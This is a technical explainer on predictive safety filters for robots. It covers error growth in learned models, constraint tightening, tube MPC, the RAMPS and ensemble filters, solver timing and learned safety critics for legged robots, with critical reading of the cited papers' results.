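Suppose the floor slopes slightly towards the wall, which adds 0.1 m/s² to the cart's acceleration, and the model leaves this out. An unmodelled acceleration w shifts the position by ½wt² after a time t. The predicted position is therefore wrong by 0.05 cm after one control period, which hardly affects a one-step check. The error grows to 1.25 cm after 0.5 s and 20 cm after 2 s, so a twenty-step plan could end 20 cm beyond the wall.

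Random errors do less harm because they partly cancel. If the unmodelled acceleration changes at random in every period, with a typical size of 0.1 m/s², the typical position error after 2 s is about 5 cm, a quarter of the error the constant slope causes.

The actuators may also be weaker than modeled. If the brakes slow the cart at 1.8 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², it needs 27.8 cm to stop from 1 m/s, 2.8 cm more than planned.

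Prediction errors grow much faster on a robot that has to balance. One example is a light pole standing upright on a pivot, with a weight at its tip 1 m above the pivot. If the measured angle is off by 0.1 degrees and no motor steadies the pole, the predicted angle is off by about 1 degree after 1 s and 26 degrees after 2 s.

Lu and colleagues give a general bound for linear models, in which a prediction t steps ahead multiplies the present state by the matrix A t times. Let ‖A‖ be the size of the estimated matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the true matrix differs from the estimate by at most ε in the same measure, the error in the t-step matrix is at most

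(‖A‖ + ε)ᵗ − ‖A‖ᵗ.

With ‖A‖ = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound on prediction error is 2% after one step, 22% after ten and 64% after 25. With ‖A‖ = 0.9, it never exceeds 9% and eventually shrinks, because the effect of old errors fades in a system that settles down by itself.

The bound can be far too pessimistic. The cart's matrix has a size of about 1.42, so the bound after ten steps is 4.9, although the ten-step matrix has a size of only 1.7. Lu and colleagues expect a safety test based on the bound to be quite loose, so they instead search numerically for the model and actions that come closest to breaking a limit. This gives a less cautious answer, but not a certain one, because the search can miss the worst case.

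### Tightening the limits along a plan

Constraint tightening allows for these errors by giving each predicted step its own margin:

1. Find a bound on the error that a single step can add.
2. Calculate how far the errors from all earlier steps can move the robot by step i.
3. Move the limit inwards by that distance at step i.
4. Plan with the ordinary model and the tightened limits.

If the cart's unmodelled acceleration is at most 0.1 m/s² in either direction, the margin at step i is 0.0005i² m. The predicted position must be at most 0.9995 m after one step and 0.95 m after ten.

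As in Wabersich and Zeilinger's recovery method, the margin of each planned state shrinks every period, which helps the planner find another plan. On the cart, it shrinks by exactly the room needed for the error that one period can cause. The end of the plan needs its own allowance because the cart may not stop exactly when the model predicts.

With a long horizon, the margins can use up all the available space. At step 45, the cart's tightened limit is about 1 cm behind the starting line at 0 m, so the planner would have to reverse a cart standing still on the line, even though the cart is in no danger there. A planner that cannot reverse the cart would find no valid plan.

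The bound in the first step comes from the learned model, and Schoellig and colleagues match common kinds of model with suitable planners. Linear regression can give a bound on the error in the model's coefficients, which a robust planner treats as a worst case. A Gaussian process, which predicts a probability distribution instead of a single value, suits a planner that tightens the limits enough to keep the probability of a violation low. Bayesian linear regression also predicts a distribution, but it can be overconfident if the engineer chose the wrong basis functions. The margins are then too small, and the engineer cannot tell this from the optimisation.

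### Feedback and tube MPC

The margins above assume that the robot carries out a fixed list of actions whatever happens on the way. In practice it would correct its course. Tube MPC includes such corrections in the prediction by planning a feedback rule:

action = planned action + K·(measured state − planned state).

The matrix K sets how strongly the robot steers back towards the plan. The states the robot can reach given the errors form a tube around the planned path, and the planner has to keep the whole tube within the limits.

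For the cart, one suitable rule reduces the acceleration by 4 m/s² for each metre the cart is ahead of the plan and by another 4 m/s² for each metre per second it is moving faster than planned. The table gives the margins needed for the position limit with and without this feedback, again for an unmodelled acceleration of up to 0.1 m/s².

| Time ahead (s) | Margin with fixed actions (cm) | Margin with feedback (cm) |
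|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.74 |
| 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| 2.0 | 20 | 2.3 |

With feedback, the margin never exceeds 2.5 cm, however long the plan is. Feedback makes little difference over the half-second the cart needs to stop from 1 m/s, but it makes much longer horizons usable.

The corrections use some of the motors' force, so the planner must hold that force in reserve. The cart's correction rule may use up to 0.13 m/s², which leaves 1.87 m/s² for planned braking. This reserve is small, but it grows with the disturbance. If the unmodelled acceleration can reach 1 m/s², the tube extends 25 cm from the plan and the reserve rises to 1.3 m/s². A planner that applies these full margins at every step can brake at just under 0.7 m/s², so it has to start braking from 1 m/s almost a metre before the wall. Full braking would stop the cart within 50 cm even against the worst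 disturbance. Between those two distances, the cart can still stop, but the planner finds no feasible plan.

### What replanning can correct

Measuring the state again before each plan removes the accumulated error in the state, but each new plan uses the same model, so its predictions contain the same error.

A filter designed for braking at 2 m/s² lets the cart with weak brakes travel at 1 m/s up to 0.75 m and then brakes fully. One period later, the cart is moving at 0.82 m/s instead of the predicted 0.80 m/s. The filter now measures the speed exactly, but the motors are already braking as hard as they can. The cart therefore reaches the wall at about 0.32 m/s, however often the filter replans.

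A controller that updates its model after each run could still learn the true strength of the brakes from the slightly high speed, provided the first run had enough margin to stay safe despite the error.

### RAMPS

*Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) combines a learned model with tightened limits and a short horizon. Its safety filter, RAMPS, uses a single linear model that predicts either the robot's state or a longer list of features that a neural network calculates from the state. The second version, a Koopman model, can represent more complicated motion and is still linear in the features, so the filter's problem remains a quadratic program.

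RAMPS applies a discrete-time barrier condition at several steps and adds an error margin to each:

h(state j steps ahead) ≥ αʲ·h(present state) + E(j).

The margin E(j) adds up the worst effects of a one-step error ε made at each of the j steps. For the cart, suppose every step can add an error of 0.01 m to position and 0.01 m/s to speed. The margin is then 1 cm after one step, 6 cm after five and 39 cm after twenty. Unlike tube MPC, the formula includes no corrective feedback, so the margin keeps growing. Ambadkar and colleagues limit the horizon to five steps.

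At every control step, RAMPS searches for the longest horizon, up to five steps, at which the quadratic program has a solution. It then applies the first action of that solution. If there is no solution at any horizon, a backup policy chooses the action.

Shortening the horizon when a longer plan fails is risky, because the longer plan may have failed because a violation is coming. In the earlier example, a push leaves the cart at 0.80 m, moving at 1 m/s. Without the barrier factor and error margins, the three-step problem has no solution, but the two-step problem does, and its solution lets the cart coast. At 0.90 m, a one-step plan lets it coast again, so the cart reaches the wall at 1 m/s instead of the 0.45 m/s possible with full braking. The barrier factor and margins in RAMPS make its short checks stricter than these, but a shorter horizon is still a weaker test.

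Ambadkar and colleagues tested RAMPS on a pendulum and four simulated walking or running robots. The largest, a humanoid, has 348 state variables. They compared RAMPS with three methods that discourage violations by penalizing them (SauteRL, CUP and P3O) and with SPICE, another filter with a learned model. The table gives the average number of violations during training. RAMPS protected policies trained with one of two learning algorithms, PPO or SAC.

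| Method | Pendulum | Hopper | Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SauteRL | 91 | 703 | 183 | 1,221 | 319 |
| CUP | 184 | 673 | 122 | 1,883 | 172 |
| P3O | 173 | 620 | 185 | 1,481 | 183 |
| SPICE, Koopman model | 87 | 459 | 169 | failed | failed |
| RAMPS, direct linear model, PPO | 69 | 193 | 7 | 162 | 137 |
| RAMPS, Koopman model, PPO | 53 | 172 | 26 | 111 | 154 |
| RAMPS, Koopman model, SAC | 25 | 49 | 21 | 242 | 11 |

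Ambadkar and colleagues report that RAMPS had up to 90% fewer violations than earlier methods. On the humanoid, though, the reduction depended on the learning algorithm. With PPO, RAMPS did only slightly better than CUP, and the results varied widely between runs. The researchers attribute this to PPO, which can become unstable when a filter changes its actions.

Without the error margin, violations continued throughout training, whatever the other settings. The horizon also had to be long enough for actions to affect the constrained quantity, but short enough to keep the model's errors from accumulating.

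The formal guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. RAMPS has no terminal set, so the theorem assumes that the program has a solution at every step. On the walking robots, the filter needed its backup policy in less than 2% of steps. The error bound ε is also an estimate, which Ambadkar and colleagues recommend setting at the 99th percentile of measured errors. The theorem must therefore allow at least a 1% chance at each step that the error exceeds ε. It adds up these probabilities over a run, so its guarantee falls to zero within 100 steps. The evidence that RAMPS is safe over longer runs is experimental.

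### A tube for each of several models

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses five small neural networks instead of one linear model with a fixed error bound. Each network predicts the next state and an ellipsoid of uncertainty around it, and the filter propagates this ellipsoid along the plan to form a tube. All five tubes must stay within the limits and end in the terminal set. Where the training data are sparse, the networks' predictions tend to differ, which makes it harder to find a plan for which all five tubes meet these conditions.

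The method starts with 8,000 measurements collected by a safe but poor controller, less than three minutes of motion at 50 measurements a second. The terminal set initially covers only the states in which episodes start, then grows during training to cover the region spanned by states from which the filter has found a plan. Gronauer and colleagues delay each enlargement by several rounds of training so that the filter cannot immediately exploit an error in the new models. They do not prove that the enlarged set is control-invariant, and their safety argument assumes that the ensemble is accurate enough.

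If the filter finds no plan, it continues with the previous one. After N failures in a row, it replaces the strict limits with soft ones that carry high penalties. Failures usually occurred in at most 2% of steps, but reached about 39% in the worst case on a simulated two-joint arm. The researchers set every entry of the feedback matrix K to 0.5 for all tasks and expect that tuning K for each robot would reduce violations.

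The tests covered a pendulum, a cart with a pole, the two-joint arm and a drone, all in simulation, with five random starts for each method. The baselines were Dalal and colleagues' safety layer and four other methods for safe reinforcement learning. The ensemble filter had far fewer violations than most of them, although the safety layer did about as well on the drone. The filter's final reward was slightly below the best-performing baseline's.

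Adding a rough physical model to the networks reduced violations by about another factor of ten, even though the physical model's parameters were wrong by 20%. The pendulum then had no violations and the drone almost none. A coarse model based on mechanics can therefore usefully supplement a learned one, particularly in states the robot has not yet visited.

Gronauer and colleagues also tried 54 combinations of settings on the pendulum, with horizons of 5, 7 and 9 steps. On average, a longer horizon made the policy learn faster but led to more violations. A longer horizon lets the robot move further from the terminal set, where data are scarcer, and makes the filter rely on predictions further into the future. The experiment does not separate these two effects, but it shows that a longer horizon can reduce safety when the model is still poor.

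### Forecasting the surroundings

Even with a perfect model of the robot, a plan can fail if it mispredicts the robot's surroundings. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) considers a simulated car that merges into traffic whose density and aggressiveness change from one episode to the next. At the start of each episode, the method estimates these conditions from a short stretch of driving. It also forecasts how they will develop and places an uncertainty region around the forecast, sized using earlier forecasting errors.

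The filter then tries many random sequences of steering, throttle and braking. For each, it predicts the clearance to the nearest vehicle and subtracts a safe distance that grows with speed. It uses a cautious estimate of the clearance and tests the least favourable conditions in the region of uncertainty. It selects the sequence with the best progress and smoothness from those that pass. If none passes, the car brakes and stays in its lane.

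In a test with frequent changes of conditions, the collision rate was 17.52% without a filter and 6.72% with a fixed safety constraint. Adapting the constraint to the estimated conditions lowered the rate to 2.74%, and forecasting lowered it to 2.03%. When the filter also allowed for forecast errors, the rate fell to 0.21%. As with RAMPS, allowing for error mattered more than prediction alone.

The full method also kept a smaller minimum distance than the fixed constraint, so it did not prevent collisions simply by staying further away. However, the results come from three random starts in a simple driving simulator where conditions never changed during an episode, so they give little evidence about a robot whose surroundings change halfway through a plan.

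### Solve time and the length of the horizon

Each extra step adds a set of actions, predicted states and constraints to the optimisation. To plan 35 steps for an arm with six joints, the solver must choose 210 joint torques and keep 420 joint angles and speeds within their limits. A general-purpose solver's computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of unknowns, so it takes about eight times as long when the horizon doubles. However, each predicted state depends only on the one before it, and a specialised solver can use this structure so that its computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

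The type of problem matters as much as its size. A solver can establish that a convex problem has no plan. When the problem is not convex and the solver finds no plan, the filter cannot quickly tell whether none exists or the solver missed one, so it has to use its backup plan, sometimes unnecessarily.

RAMPS solves convex problems with horizons of up to five steps, and its average computing time ranged from 0.23 ms per step for the pendulum to 0.40 ms for the ant. The ensemble filter solves nonlinear problems that contain five neural networks. Gronauer and colleagues measured the following times for their pendulum on one core of a 2.2 GHz Intel Core i7 processor.

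| Horizon (steps) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve time (ms) | 120 | 676 | 1,314 | 4,955 | 7,889 | 10,675 | 14,925 |

At 50 actions a second, a control period lasts 20 ms, and even the three-step problem takes six times that long to solve. Quadrupling the horizon from three to twelve steps made the solver 124 times slower, whereas cubic growth would have made it 64 times slower. Larger networks also slow the solver. With 180 units in each hidden layer instead of 20, a single five-step plan took 72 seconds.

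These times are somewhat longer than a controller would need in practice, because the solver began each problem from scratch. A controller that replans every period can start from its previous plan, shifted forward by one period, which is often close to the new solution. Even so, Gronauer and colleagues say the method needs to be faster before anyone can use it on a real robot.

A low average solve time also does not guarantee that a filter is fast enough. A filter that takes 0.4 ms on average but occasionally takes 30 ms will miss some deadlines in a 20 ms control loop. The designer needs to know the longest possible solve time or have a backup action for when the solver is late.

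### The delay from a slow solver

A real robot keeps moving while the solver runs, whereas a simulation can be paused. At 1 m/s, the cart travels 1 cm for every 10 ms of computing, and this delay can cancel the benefit of a longer horizon. Without a terminal set, extending the cart's horizon from five steps to six removed the last 1 cm of overshoot. If the sixth step adds more than 10 ms to the solve time, the cart travels more than 1 cm farther during the delay, which outweighs that improvement.

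If a solve predictably takes 0.1 s, the planner can compensate for the delay by first predicting where the cart will be in 0.1 s, given the actions already sent to the motors, and planning from there. An unmodelled acceleration of 0.1 m/s² adds only 0.05 cm of position error during that time.

Compensation does not help with events that occur while the solver is running. If a person steps in front of the cart just after a solve has started, the resulting plan does not account for the person. The cart cannot react until the next solve finishes, and it travels 20 cm during the two 0.1 s solves.

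A designer can shorten the calculation by using a simpler model or longer time steps towards the end of the plan. Longer steps cover the same time with fewer unknowns, but the planner then checks the limits less often. The designer can also replace part of the plan with a learned estimate of whether the robot can stay safe.

### A slow planner with a fast barrier filter

A robot can also divide the work between a slow controller that plans over a long horizon and a fast one that checks each action before it reaches the motors.

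Suppose the cart's planner produces a new plan only every 0.5 s. When the cart is at 0.25 m and moving at 1 m/s, the planner decides to coast for 0.5 s and then brake, which would stop the cart exactly at the wall. Immediately after this decision, a push raises the speed to 1.2 m/s. When the planner next runs, the cart is at 0.85 m and needs another 0.36 m to stop, so it hits the wall.

An added filter that applies the braking rule every 0.01 s measures the new speed almost immediately and starts braking at about 0.64 m, in time to stop at the wall. A fast check of p ≤ 1 would not have prevented the collision.

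*Multi-Layered Safety for Legged Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Grandia, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) uses this division for walking over stepping stones. The robot must put each foot on a stone and also keep its balance over the following steps. A controller that considers only the next foothold may choose one from which the robot cannot continue safely. Grandia and colleagues describe earlier methods as either prioritizing immediate foot placement over long-term balance or coordinating the two with rules of thumb.

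In their design, a slow MPC plans the motion of the body and legs over a longer horizon. A fast tracking controller then calculates the joint torques needed to follow this plan. Both include barrier conditions for safe foot placement, so the planner accounts for the restrictions that the fast controller will later enforce. The researchers tested the design in simulation and on ANYmal, a four-legged robot.

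The two layers need compatible limits. If the cart's planner used the actual wall at 1 m as its limit but the fast filter used 0.9 m, the planner would keep sending the cart to positions that the filter blocks. A planner that includes the filter's limit can avoid this conflict or choose another route.

*Layered Safety* (2026) uses barrier-function filters in several stages to avoid collisions. Even with added fast stages, a controller still needs a suitable safe set. When a robot walks on stepping stones, a fast filter can correct a foot that is about to miss its stone, but the robot needs the longer plan to choose a stone from which it can keep walking.

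## Learned models that warn of failure several steps ahead

A walking robot can scuff a foot, stay upright for several more control periods and then fall. A one-step check would not detect the problem at the scuff, and a planner could predict the fall only with an accurate model of how feet strike and slip on the ground. Another option is to train a safety critic, usually a neural network, on past runs to predict which states tend to end in failure within the next H steps. Because the critic learns this during training, the robot can evaluate it in every control period and correct its actions almost as quickly as with a one-step check.

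### How the policy shapes the labels

A critic learns from labeled recordings of states. Suppose the cart always follows its own policy and drives toward the wall at 1 m/s. An engineer labels a state unsafe if the cart passes the wall within H steps. A filter then lets the cart coast as long as the next state is safe by these labels. Otherwise, the filter brakes fully until the cart stops.

With H = 2, positions up to 0.80 m count as safe, so the cart may start braking as late as 0.80 m and overshoot the wall by 5 cm. With H = 3, the boundary moves back to 0.70 m and the cart always stops in time. With H = 10, only positions up to 0 m count as safe, and the filter stops the cart at least 75 cm before the wall.

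The labels for H = 10 are correct, because a cart that keeps coasting from 0.1 m hits the wall within a second. But they only describe what happens under this policy and don't show whether the cart could still stop in time. If the labels came from a cart that brakes fully, any horizon of five steps or more would correctly mark the safe positions at 1 m/s. A critic's best horizon therefore depends on the policy that produced its data, and a change of policy can make the labels wrong.

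### A critic for a four-legged robot

Ju, Peters and Arenz built a critic network for a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. They label a state 1 if the run continues for the next H steps without a failure, and 0 otherwise. The critic learns to predict the probability that a state's label is 1.

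The method gives an unsafe example less weight the further it is from the failure, because a distant failure is weaker evidence that the state was unsafe. A state n steps before the failure has a weight of 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.77 at five steps and 0.28 at 25. Failures also become rare as the policy improves, and a critic trained only on recent data would lose its ability to recognize them. The method therefore stores safe and unsafe examples separately and draws 80% of each training batch from the unsafe ones. Some of these come from earlier, less capable versions of the policy, so they may lead the critic to overestimate the risk in states that the current policy can handle.

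With labels alone, the critic's score could jump from high to low just before a fall. A second term in the training objective, the temporal-consistency loss, discourages this with a condition like that of a discrete-time barrier function. Across consecutive safe states, the score's distance above a threshold of 0.5 should shrink by no more than half at each step. A score of 0.9, for example, should not fall below 0.7 in one step. Training also penalises a score that rises too quickly in unsafe states. According to the text, the score should fall there, but the printed formula allows it to close up to half its gap to the threshold. A third term penalises steep changes in the score between similar states.

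A single network can give a confident but wrong prediction for states unlike those in its training data. Ju and colleagues train five networks and average the two lowest predicted probabilities of staying safe, which are the most pessimistic 40%. If the five probabilities are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the method uses 0.55 instead of the mean of 0.77. This helps where the networks disagree, but all five learn from the same data and may agree on a wrong prediction.

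### Correcting the action and training the policy

The filter corrects actions with a closed-form projection like the one in Dalal and colleagues' safety layer, but uses a linear approximation of the critic's score in place of the safety signal:

u_safe = u_policy + d·g / (g·g + σ²/λ).

Here g contains the score's sensitivities to the action, and d is how far the score for the policy's action falls short of the barrier condition, or zero if it meets the condition. The extra term contains σ, the spread of the five predictions, and a constant λ, set to 1,000. Disagreement among the predictions therefore lowers the pessimistic score, which triggers more corrections, but it also makes each correction smaller.

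The second effect is usually slight. With σ = 0.2, the extra term is only 0.00004, so it matters mainly where the score barely changes with the action. There it reduces the very large corrections that Dalal and colleagues' formula can produce. The program still contains no actuator limits.

Ju and colleagues tried two ways of predicting the next score. The first uses the simulator's equations to calculate the next state and then scores that state. The second, which they chose for the main tests, scores the present state and action together and doesn't need the equations during operation. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the first method at one point predicted a drop to about 0.5 when the actual score stayed close to 1, and the filter then made unnecessary corrections. The second method coped better with pushes, while the first did better when random errors in the actions were frequent.

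The filter also runs during training, and the policy's objective includes an anticipation loss, the squared distance between the policy's average action and the corrected one. This loss trains the policy to propose actions that need smaller corrections, which matters because the linear approximation is reliable only near the proposed action. Like the penalty in Markgraf and colleagues' work, it also restores a training signal that the projection hides.

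### Tests with noisy actions and pushes

Ju and colleagues had the simulated Go2 walk on flat and uneven ground under two kinds of disturbance, and varied how often each occurred. The first added random errors to the policy's actions, with a standard deviation of half the action range. The second abruptly changed the velocity of the robot's body and the positions and speeds of its joints, at twice the strength used in training.

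The comparison covered three controllers. The first was plain PPO, trained with random variations in the robot's mass, friction, sensor noise and delays. The second added a filter with a neural barrier function, which a neural network learns from data. The third used the receding-horizon critic.

Plain PPO soon failed in most runs with action noise, even when the noise was infrequent. Both filters kept many more runs going, and the critic did best, with the largest advantage over plain PPO at moderate and high noise rates. Pushes reduced success more gradually for all three methods, but the ranking stayed the same. The paper gives these success rates only as curves. All the tests were in simulation, and Ju and colleagues propose fine-tuning the critic on real-robot data as future work.

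The two filters differ in both training and horizon, so this comparison can't show how much the longer horizon contributed. A separate test of four horizons gives better evidence.

### Half a second or a full second

At 50 control steps a second, horizons (H) of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps cover 0.02, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 second. Every horizon gave better results than plain PPO. With H = 1, the success rate fell as the disturbances grew stronger. H = 25 was the most consistent, with the best or nearly the best success rate in most conditions. H = 50 tended to have lower returns than H = 25 and sometimes a lower success rate, mainly when pushes were frequent and the ground was uneven.

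Ju and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning from distant outcomes. What happens over a full second depends more on later actions and disturbances, so the labels are noisier. Suppose each step carries a 1% chance of a push that topples the robot from any posture. With H = 1, 1% of otherwise safe states would be labeled unsafe. With H = 25, 22% would be, and with H = 50, almost 40%.

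A critic trained on such labels tends to overfit its training conditions and be overcautious in new ones. The filter then intervenes more often, which slows the robot and can make it fail. The cart with H = 10 had a similar problem, although its labels contained no noise.

The result does not support half a second as a general rule, because it comes from one robot, one set of disturbances and one training method, and the paper tested no horizons between 25 and 50 steps. The paper also lists H = 5 in its settings but chooses H = 25 in its text, so it is unclear which horizon the main comparison used.

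### How early a warning comes

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to reduce the damage when a humanoid robot falls, not to prevent the fall. When its predictor detects a fall that the robot can no longer avoid, a second policy takes over and moves the body to soften the impact.

The dataset contains 81,920 simulated runs in which pushes, slips, trips, delays and sensor errors caused failures. The first two thirds of each run count as safe and the last 100 ms before the robot hits the ground count as falling. The predictor doesn't learn from the part in between, where it is unclear whether the robot could have recovered. In a variant that counted the last 200 ms as falling, leaving out the middle part cut the false-alarm rate from 0.35% to 0.06%.

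Ju and colleagues trained a predictor of this kind for the Go2 and compared it with their critic under pushes.

| Measure | Ground | Receding-horizon critic | SafeFall-style predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average warning before failure (steps) | Flat | 30.0 | 12.1 |
| | Uneven | 24.8 | 16.8 |
| Failures missed (%) | Flat | 8.0 | 16.8 |
| | Uneven | 17.6 | 24.8 |
| False alarms (%) | Flat | 7.4 | 1.6 |
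| | Uneven | 6.1 | 1.3 |

The critic gave 0.5 to 0.6 s of warning, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 s for the other method, but it raised more than four times as many false alarms. The paper also reports accuracies of only 55 to 62% for both methods, which are hard to reconcile with such low error rates, so the percentages may be unreliable.

Part of the difference comes from the choice of labels. In Meng and colleagues' tests on a humanoid, extending the falling period from 100 to 400 ms raised the average warning time from 0.29 to 0.70 s and the false-alarm rate from 0.04% to 0.16%. A late, high-confidence warning suits a system that abandons walking when it acts, but a filter that makes small corrections needs an early warning and can tolerate more false alarms.

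Meng and colleagues also tested their system on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. The predictor takes less than 0.5 ms per step and raised no false alarms in controlled push tests. In a measured fall, the protective policy lowered the peak impulse by 22% compared with only damping the joints. The protective policy still worked when they switched to a walking controller with a different gait, but they had to retrain the predictor because it had learned to recognize falls only under the original controller.

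### A penalty large enough to deter every unsafe path

Short predictions can also help train the policy itself to avoid states from which failure is inevitable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but lies outside the viability kernel. They assume that a violation soon follows from any such state, within some number of steps H*, whatever the robot does.

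For the cart at speeds up to 1 m/s, H* is 5, the number of steps it takes to stop from 1 m/s. An engineer only has to specify which states are violations, not which are irrecoverable.

The method changes the reward so that a violation costs C at every step from then on, for ever. Let each ordinary step earn between r_min and r_max, and let a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as one now, with γ slightly below 1. A path that reaches a violation after H* steps can earn at most

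(r_max(1 − γ^H*) − C·γ^H*) / (1 − γ),

because the best it can do is collect r_max until the violation and pay C afterwards. A robot that stays safe for ever earns at least r_min/(1 − γ). The second amount is larger whenever

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

With a penalty of this size, the worst safe path yields more reward than the best unsafe one, so a policy that maximises reward never takes an unsafe action.

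The proof leaves out one time step. It takes one action to enter an irrecoverable state and up to H* more steps to reach the violation, so the exponent should be H* + 1, which is six for the cart. If the cart's reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, C must be above 0.062. This small penalty is enough because it applies at every later step, and the total of about 6.2 exceeds the reward the cart could collect in six steps. A failure that took 500 steps to develop would require C above 151, so the method relies on failures that follow quickly.

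### From the proof to a working algorithm

The argument assumes that the robot knows its dynamics. With a learned model, Thomas and colleagues replace each prediction with a set of possible next states and value an action by the worst of them. If the set always contains the true next state, this value never exceeds the true one. An action is therefore safe if it has the highest value and that value is at least r_min/(1 − γ). In unfamiliar states the sets have to be large, and there may be no action that reaches this threshold, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee safety.

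The practical algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), trains several neural networks as models. It simulates the policy for H steps from states the robot has visited, then trains the policy on both real and simulated experience. Many of the violations it learns from therefore happen only in simulation. This partly answers Dalal and colleagues' objection that a robot must crash often before a penalty has any effect.

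SMBPO averages the models' predictions instead of taking the worst one, because using the worst case was too cautious and limited exploration. The safety theorem therefore doesn't apply to the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested.

The experiments with SMBPO used four simulated robots (a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid), with five random starts each. A horizon of 10 steps worked slightly better than 5. SMBPO achieved returns similar to or higher than those of four methods that learn without a dynamics model, with a fraction of their violations. Raising C reduced violations further but slowed task learning. Violations still occurred, and nothing corrects the policy's mistaken actions in operation.

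The theory also assumes that an action taken in a given state always has the same result, which isn't true if the robot can be pushed or can slip. An appendix sketches a version for random dynamics, in which p is the risk at which an action becomes unacceptable and q is the smallest probability that such an action leads to a violation within H steps. The derivation only works if qγᴴ is larger than p, but according to the same appendix, q can't exceed p. For ordinary positive rewards, no penalty meets the condition, so the guarantee in this form doesn't cover random disturbances.

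### Critics with no fixed horizon

Some critics don't require choosing H because they count all later violations, giving distant ones less weight. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) learn the expected total of future violations under a policy and add it as a constraint to ATACOM, which by itself ensures safety only from step to step. Their estimate doesn't assume that the run ends at the first violation, so the robot can learn to retreat from one. The states where the estimate is zero form the policy's feasible set, which is empty for the cart's own policy.

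*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a long-term critic on a real Unitree Go1, a smaller relative of the Go2. A fast policy runs towards a goal at up to 3.1 m/s, and the critic predicts whether the robot will get there without a collision. If it predicts failure, the robot searches for a speed and turning rate that the critic rates as safe, and a recovery policy carries them out. The team chose this approach partly because simplified models of a legged robot fail when its feet slip, and planning with them takes too long at high speed.

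The critic learned from 200,000 simulated runs of the fast policy. A danger signal that jumps at impact had already caused problems for the safety layer in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, so He and colleagues raised the signal gradually over the last ten steps before each collision. With this change, 5.7% of simulated runs ended in a collision, compared with 14.7% without it and 21.7% for the fast policy alone.

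However, most of the prevented collisions did not become successes. The success rate rose only from 77.3% to 79.1%, while the share of runs that timed out rose from 1% to 15.2%. In the real world, the robot succeeded in at least nine of ten runs at each of three sites. Its one collision in a dim corridor involved an object that the vision system had missed. The critic had trained with stationary obstacles, and a moving obstacle can still hit the robot if it is faster than the recovery policy.

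### Learned estimates inside planners and training programmes

A critic can also replace the terminal set in a short plan. *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (Zheng, Sood and colleagues, 2026) trains one to estimate the robot's smallest clearance from an obstacle if a recovery policy took over at the end of the plan. A Go2 robot had no collisions in 50 randomised trials, which is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6%. The planner needed much less computation than versions with a long horizon.

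*Shield-Loco* (2026) combines a learned value function with physics simulations to choose where a four-legged robot puts its feet. It substantially reduced violations in simulation and on a real robot, but it was tested only on flat ground and has no theoretical guarantee. The remaining violations occurred while a leg was moving between two safe footholds, a gap like the one between control steps in the braking rule.

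*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic only to decide which terrain and disturbances a policy should practise more, and discards it after training. The 10% of states with the highest predicted risk were followed by collisions within two seconds at almost seven times the average rate. That is accurate enough for choosing training conditions, where a false alarm only wastes some practice time.

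With the resulting policies, real ANYmal robots hit a lower leg in 10.7% of 300 crossings of a 25 cm step, compared with 29% for policies trained on the conditions where they were improving fastest. On a staircase, the robots hit a lower leg in none of 50 trials, compared with 33 of 50 with the standard training. But foot scuffs on the 25 cm step doubled, from about 14 to 29 per 100 crossings. The critic had never learned to predict scuffs because the safety cost counted contacts of the thigh and lower leg but not of the foot.
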